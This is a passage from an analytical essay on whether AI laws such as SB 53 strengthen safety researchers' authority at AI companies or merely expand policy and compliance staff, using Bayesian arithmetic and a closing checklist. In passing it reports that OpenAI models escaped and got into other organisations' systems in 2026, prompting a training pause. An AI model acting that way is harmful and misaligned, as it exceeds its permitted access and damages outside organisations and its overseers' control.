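There is less evidence from these industries that compliance staff restrict what experts may say, though Google is one example. Reuters reported in December 2020 that the company had introduced a review of research on sensitive topics that required its scientists to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. Lawyers at an AI company have another reason to ask for softer wording, since a researcher's memo could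 become evidence in court.

The most familiar complaint about compliance is that it becomes a matter of filling in checklists, and there is good evidence for this. Deng and colleagues cite studies of finance, recruitment and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply. Companies in these industries often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

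Software now makes it easier to comply only on paper. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 automated tools that assess whether a company meets the AI Act. They found that quality varied widely, and judged the tools fit only for early orientation and likely to give users a false sense of compliance. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), which surveyed only 15 people, found that 40% relied on checklists, tables or wiki pages to handle compliance.

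A checklist can still help an expert if one of its items requires judgement. For example, the lead tester would have to sign an item stating that a test was long enough to find the problem, and could refuse.

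## Does the evidence for regulatory influence confuse the two groups?

Few people confuse the two groups of staff outright. Since 2024, researchers, advocates, former staff and company officials have argued that AI laws, or the threat of them, make companies take safety more seriously. None of those quoted below cites the hiring of lobbyists or lawyers as proof, and most point to documents that companies must publish. The confusion comes later, when somebody writes "safety team" without asking who is on it, or combines different things into one score.

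### Claims about documents

Many of the claims come from the debate over SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Anthropic predicted that tying a company's liability to its protocol would encourage good protocols. It wanted to "systematize and incentivize this attitude across the industry", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), and was content to let each company settle the details. *Guide to SB 1047* predicted that companies might do a better job if everyone could see what they were doing.

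A year later, Anthropic (2025) made a stronger claim about SB 53, which did become law. It wrote that without the law, labs "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". This claim is hard to test, because if the programmes stay the same size, the law may have protected them or the labs might have kept them anyway.

The phrase "safety and disclosure programs" also covers both groups of staff. A company could halve its testing team, double the group that writes its public reports, and keep the combined programme the same size. Anthropic's evidence mostly concerned disclosure through published frameworks, reports on new models and notices of serious incidents.

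Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* supported New York's bill by analogy to data security. New York already requires companies to protect consumers' data, and its attorney general has won lawsuits and settlements against those that don't. That is decent evidence that enforcement can improve data security, but it doesn't show whether security engineers gained any say over product launches. The bill described in the article also barred companies from releasing models that their own tests found unreasonably likely to cause a catastrophe. Such a rule would let a researcher's test result directly block a launch, which California's law does not.

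These documents are also hard to treat as an effect of the law, because legislators copied what companies were already doing. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other companies already followed, and a California State Senate press release said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Anthropic recalled in 2026 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks broadly like its own within months of its first one in September 2023. Company practice in 2026 closely matches the law, but companies would be doing much of this even if the law had never passed.

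### Claims about authority and decisions

Evidence about formal authority is scarcer. Abra Ganz and Karl Koch, who both work on whistleblowing, offer something fairly close in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, which cites research showing that when regulators take whistleblowing seriously, companies improve their internal reporting policies. Researchers would be among the main users of a better reporting channel, but the people who receive their warnings could still go ahead with the launch.

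OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest case of legal pressure changing what a company's directors must consider. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before they allowed it, according to the group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group considers the most important to be a requirement that the new company's directors consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions, so they may no longer weigh a delay against next quarter's revenue. This gives directors more reason to listen to a researcher's warning, but the legal duty applies only to the directors.

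Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, comes closest to claiming that outside pressure changes who works on safety. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) thought it possible that external pressure could lead companies with unconcerned leaders to hire people who take AI risk seriously. The pressure would have to respond to companies' "actual practices, not just the text of their policies". This claim avoids confusing the two groups because it is about people who care about the risk, and it warns that pressure over written policies alone won't bring them in. Karnofsky gave no example of a company where this had happened.

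He did give examples of changed decisions, but credited them to a voluntary policy. Anthropic's policy called for models that could resist jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons, and he said researchers prioritized building filters for this largely because of that requirement. Installing the filters took help from many departments that had other work, and the people asking for help could cite the published goal. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards, colleagues would often object to loosening a filter or exempting a customer by saying "we'll have to explain why in our next update on that report".

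That is effective authority, and it came from a document. Karnofsky was describing the success of a policy he had worked on, which is a reason to discount his account somewhat, but the details are specific and he was frank about the policy's failures. His account indirectly supports the argument for disclosure laws, because if a voluntary report can make people hesitate before weakening a safeguard, a compulsory one might too.

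*SB 1047*, a newsletter essay whose author worried about what would follow if the bill of that name failed, held that the big labs were for the most part seriously committed to safety even without regulation. If so, a safety team that grows after a law passes might have grown anyway.

### Lobbyists on the other side

Some former staff have argued that policy teams work against safety rules. David Evan Harris, a former member of Meta's responsible AI team, told a congressional hearing that chief executives call for regulation while their lobbyists aim at "killing or hobbling" every AI bill, as *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* reported. This is surely an overstatement, since Anthropic lobbied for SB 53.

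OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is a more specific example. The company said it supported the bill's intent but preferred federal law. Two of its former researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, were "disappointed but not surprised", according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*. An extra lobbyist at OpenAI that summer would have argued against what the two researchers wanted.

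By September 2026 the company was backing several safety bills, so an extra lobbyist then might have been lobbying for them. A count of lobbyists doesn't show what they are lobbying for or against, and that alone makes it a poor measure of researchers' standing.

### How the groups get mixed up

Short news reports can leave "safety" undefined. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in TIME's summary line that OpenAI had "shifted resources towards safety". The resources could be computing power, engineers or money, and "safety" could mean alignment research or server security, so readers can't tell from that line whether researchers gained anything. The White House Accord could be misread in the same way, because a team formed "to monitor model safety", in the wording Stan reported, could consist of auditors.

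Secondhand accounts can also overstate authority. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts, staff "are expected to pause the activity", an instruction they might dispute. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* makes this sound like an automatic stop that nobody can overrule, saying the flagged process "is immediately halted".

Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's government affairs staff, published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* on 9 September 2026. The essay endorsed four Californian bills and described new technical safeguards, including an alignment test that Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the policy work had produced the test.

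Lehane wrote that "laws alone will not make advanced AI safe", and he said a recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to support some bills it had earlier declined to endorse. Evidence of such a jump comes from people who test models, so the technical staff may have influenced the policy staff here. It would be a mistake to count the endorsements as evidence that the policy staff influenced the technical staff.

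METR at one point counted twelve published frontier safety policies, which is a good count of documents. But a score that adds documents to research capacity can hide the difference between them. In an invented example, a scorecard gives up to 50 points for governance documents and up to 50 for the staff and computing power available for safety research. A company starts with 20 for documents and 30 for research, a total of 50. After a new law passes, it hires compliance staff and publishes everything the law requires, which raises its document score to 45. Two of its best testers also leave, and its research score drops to 22. The total rises by about a third, to 67, even though the research score has fallen by more than a quarter. Reporting the two scores separately would show the decline.

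### What each kind of evidence is worth

A little arithmetic shows why hiring is such weak evidence. The question is whether regulatory pressure has given researchers at some company more authority. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if they gained authority ÷ chance of it if they didn't)

All the numbers here are made up, including the starting 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that researchers gained authority.

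| What an outsider learns | Chance if researchers gained authority | Chance if they didn't | Odds multiplied by | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company hired more policy staff | 95% | 95% | 1 | 20% |
| It delayed a release and attributed the delay to a legal duty | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |
| It announced no such delay | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 16% |

Policy hiring isn't evidence of whether a company's safety researchers have authority. A fast-growing company dealing with defence contracts, copyright lawsuits and export controls will hire lobbyists whatever its researchers are allowed to do. Fifty more hires add no evidence if they were equally likely in both cases.

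The delay is unlikely in both cases, but it is much better evidence because it is six times as likely in one as in the other, and only that ratio matters.

Secrecy changes the third row most. Suppose the public hears about only one in three of these delays. The chances of hearing of one drop to 10% and about 1.7%. Their ratio is still six, so a delay that becomes public is as strong evidence as before. But hearing of none now lowers a 20% probability only to about 19%. Companies usually keep such delays quiet, so the lack of a public case in which a researcher invoked a law should count only slightly against the idea that it happens.

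Two cautions apply to the ratio of six. First, a delay attributed to a legal duty warrants that ratio only if it started from something a researcher found. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 also had a legal cause, but its ratio is near one because the government made the decision.

The second caution is against counting the same event more than once. Heath's report, eWeek's, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) and many others all cover OpenAI's August pause. A reader who multiplied the odds once for each article would become nearly certain on the basis of a single event.

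### Three periods when the two moved apart

On at least three occasions, the number of policy staff and researchers' authority did not rise together. If they always had, it would be hard to tell which of them regulation affected.

In 2025, Anthropic's lobbying rose steeply while federal pressure fell, so anyone using lobbying to gauge federal safety rules would have thought they were getting stricter. That May, Anthropic also switched on its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse under its own policy, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. An assessment of the model's dangers therefore changed what the company did even as federal pressure fell.

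Evidence from this period can't show that regulation was irrelevant. California and the European Union were both adding duties in 2025, and a company that favors state laws has a reason to lobby when the federal government tries to abolish them. Anthropic also had far more money and staff at the end of the year than at the start.

The second period, early 2026, is the best evidence against using policy growth to measure researchers' authority. On 24 February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Its lobbying reached a new high that quarter, and in March it was tripling its policy team. The policy team was growing just as researchers lost their strongest formal means of influence, so anyone judging their authority by policy growth would have wrongly concluded that it was rising.

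It is much harder to say why Anthropic dropped the commitment. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive complained of competitors "blazing ahead". Anthropic also listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and two technical problems: its tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous, and no company could meet the highest safeguards alone. Karnofsky denied that a sudden loss of hope in regulation had prompted the change. He had been pushing for it since February 2025, mainly to fix design flaws.

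None of these explanations involves the policy team, but two involve a lack of regulation. If weak laws contributed to the loss of the commitment, stronger laws might have saved it. The episode therefore gives some support to the idea that regulation has an effect, but it counts against measuring that effect by headcount.

Researchers may also have lost less authority than the change in wording suggests. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls. When a researcher's finding can halt the company, many colleagues will hope for a particular result. He expected the new published goals to work about as well, through embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance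 reviews. He may be right, but he designed the goals and is only forecasting their effect.

The third period is the summer and autumn of 2026, when OpenAI tightened its control of training after its models got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI cited the incident, its tests on Astra and "rapid progress in our internal research" as reasons for urgency, but it cited no law. This is decent evidence that a company can expand its technical safeguards quickly without a legal duty to do so.

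OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August under its own framework, which is also evidence against a view that many people held in February. Karnofsky, for example, did not believe that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Someone who shares his view could reply that a two-week pause isn't significant or, more convincingly, that the escaped models had more to do with the pause than the framework did.

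The European Commission's new enforcement powers may also have contributed, and by September OpenAI faced other pressures. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) attributed the company's more cautious mood to warnings from former researchers, resignations and security disclosures. Siddiqui also reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. A company with that kind of shortage may find it a little easier to give up some training, since customers are waiting to use the machines. So many causes operated within two months that nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed to the change.

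### The case for counting compliance staff

Someone who treats compliance hiring as evidence could reasonably reply that the same law that makes a company hire a lawyer may also make its executives listen to a tester, since both reduce the risk of breaking that law. Hiring would then be a sign, though not a cause, of a pressure that also helps researchers.

The reply works only if hiring is less likely when researchers gain nothing. Suppose the chance of hiring is 95% when researchers gain authority and 80% when they don't, instead of 95% in both cases. Hiring then raises the odds that researchers gained authority by about a fifth, which moves a 20% chance to only 23%. Compliance posts tied to AI law are stronger evidence than lobbying posts because a company has fewer other reasons to create them.

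Compliance staff can also help researchers directly. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide to the new rules for employees of AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that SB 53 requires large developers to have a process through which staff who manage risk can report a catastrophic danger anonymously and reach the company's leaders. The company must also give the person monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done. The process will often be run by a compliance officer like the one Anthropic wanted to hire in Dublin, who regularly briefs the board.

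The EU Code also recommends that the people who evaluate a model have at least twenty business days with it before release. A researcher who has had only nine days can cite this recommendation when asking for more time. That is harder to refuse than a request without a number behind it, particularly if a compliance officer is in the room. The recommendation allows some flexibility, so the company may still refuse.

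The reply's most important point is that SB 53 makes a company's published framework binding, so a researcher can raise a legal objection to a launch that breaks it. How much this helps depends on which document the company chooses as its framework. Anthropic, like OpenAI, handles its legal duties separately, through documents that include a Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", but the company didn't design it to be comprehensive. It calls the goals in its safety roadmap public targets rather than hard commitments. The legally binding document may therefore contain the fewest promises that researchers care about.

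Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change seven months before Newsom signed the law, so the company probably didn't act out of concern that a court might enforce the commitment. Other companies could still abandon a burdensome promise for that reason.

Enforcement of SB 53 is also weak. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". The state must rely on news reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Legislators had removed a requirement for audits, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that catching a violation would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. This arrangement serves the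 public poorly, but it gives researchers leverage, because they are the people most likely to recognise a violation and their executives know it. Researchers would probably still prefer an inspector, because reporting a violation themselves could put their careers at risk.

On balance, the reply supports the claim that hiring a compliance officer is slight evidence that researchers have gained something. The evidence is stronger if the officer's duties include passing on researchers' findings or protecting their time. The reply doesn't support the same claim about hiring lobbyists.

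### A checklist for new claims

Six companies have promised to form their internal teams by 31 December 2026. Someone will then claim that government pressure has strengthened AI safety teams. These questions should help readers assess that claim and later ones.

1. Do the people on the team produce tests and safeguards, or evidence that others have done so? Renaming an existing team adds nobody to either group.
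2. Is the evidence a hire, a document, a power or a changed decision? A claim about researchers' authority needs one of the last two.
3. How likely was this anyway? The deadline makes an announcement nearly certain, so the announcement itself is worth almost nothing.
4. Which came first? If the team, the test or the policy existed before the government asked for it, the government can't have caused it, though it may help to keep it.
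5. What else changed at the same time? An escaped model, a rival's launch, a share sale or a shortage of computing power could each explain a new safeguard.
6. Has anyone on the team found a problem that made the company do something it didn't want to do? A good answer would include a date, the name of whoever decided, and the rule that they cited.
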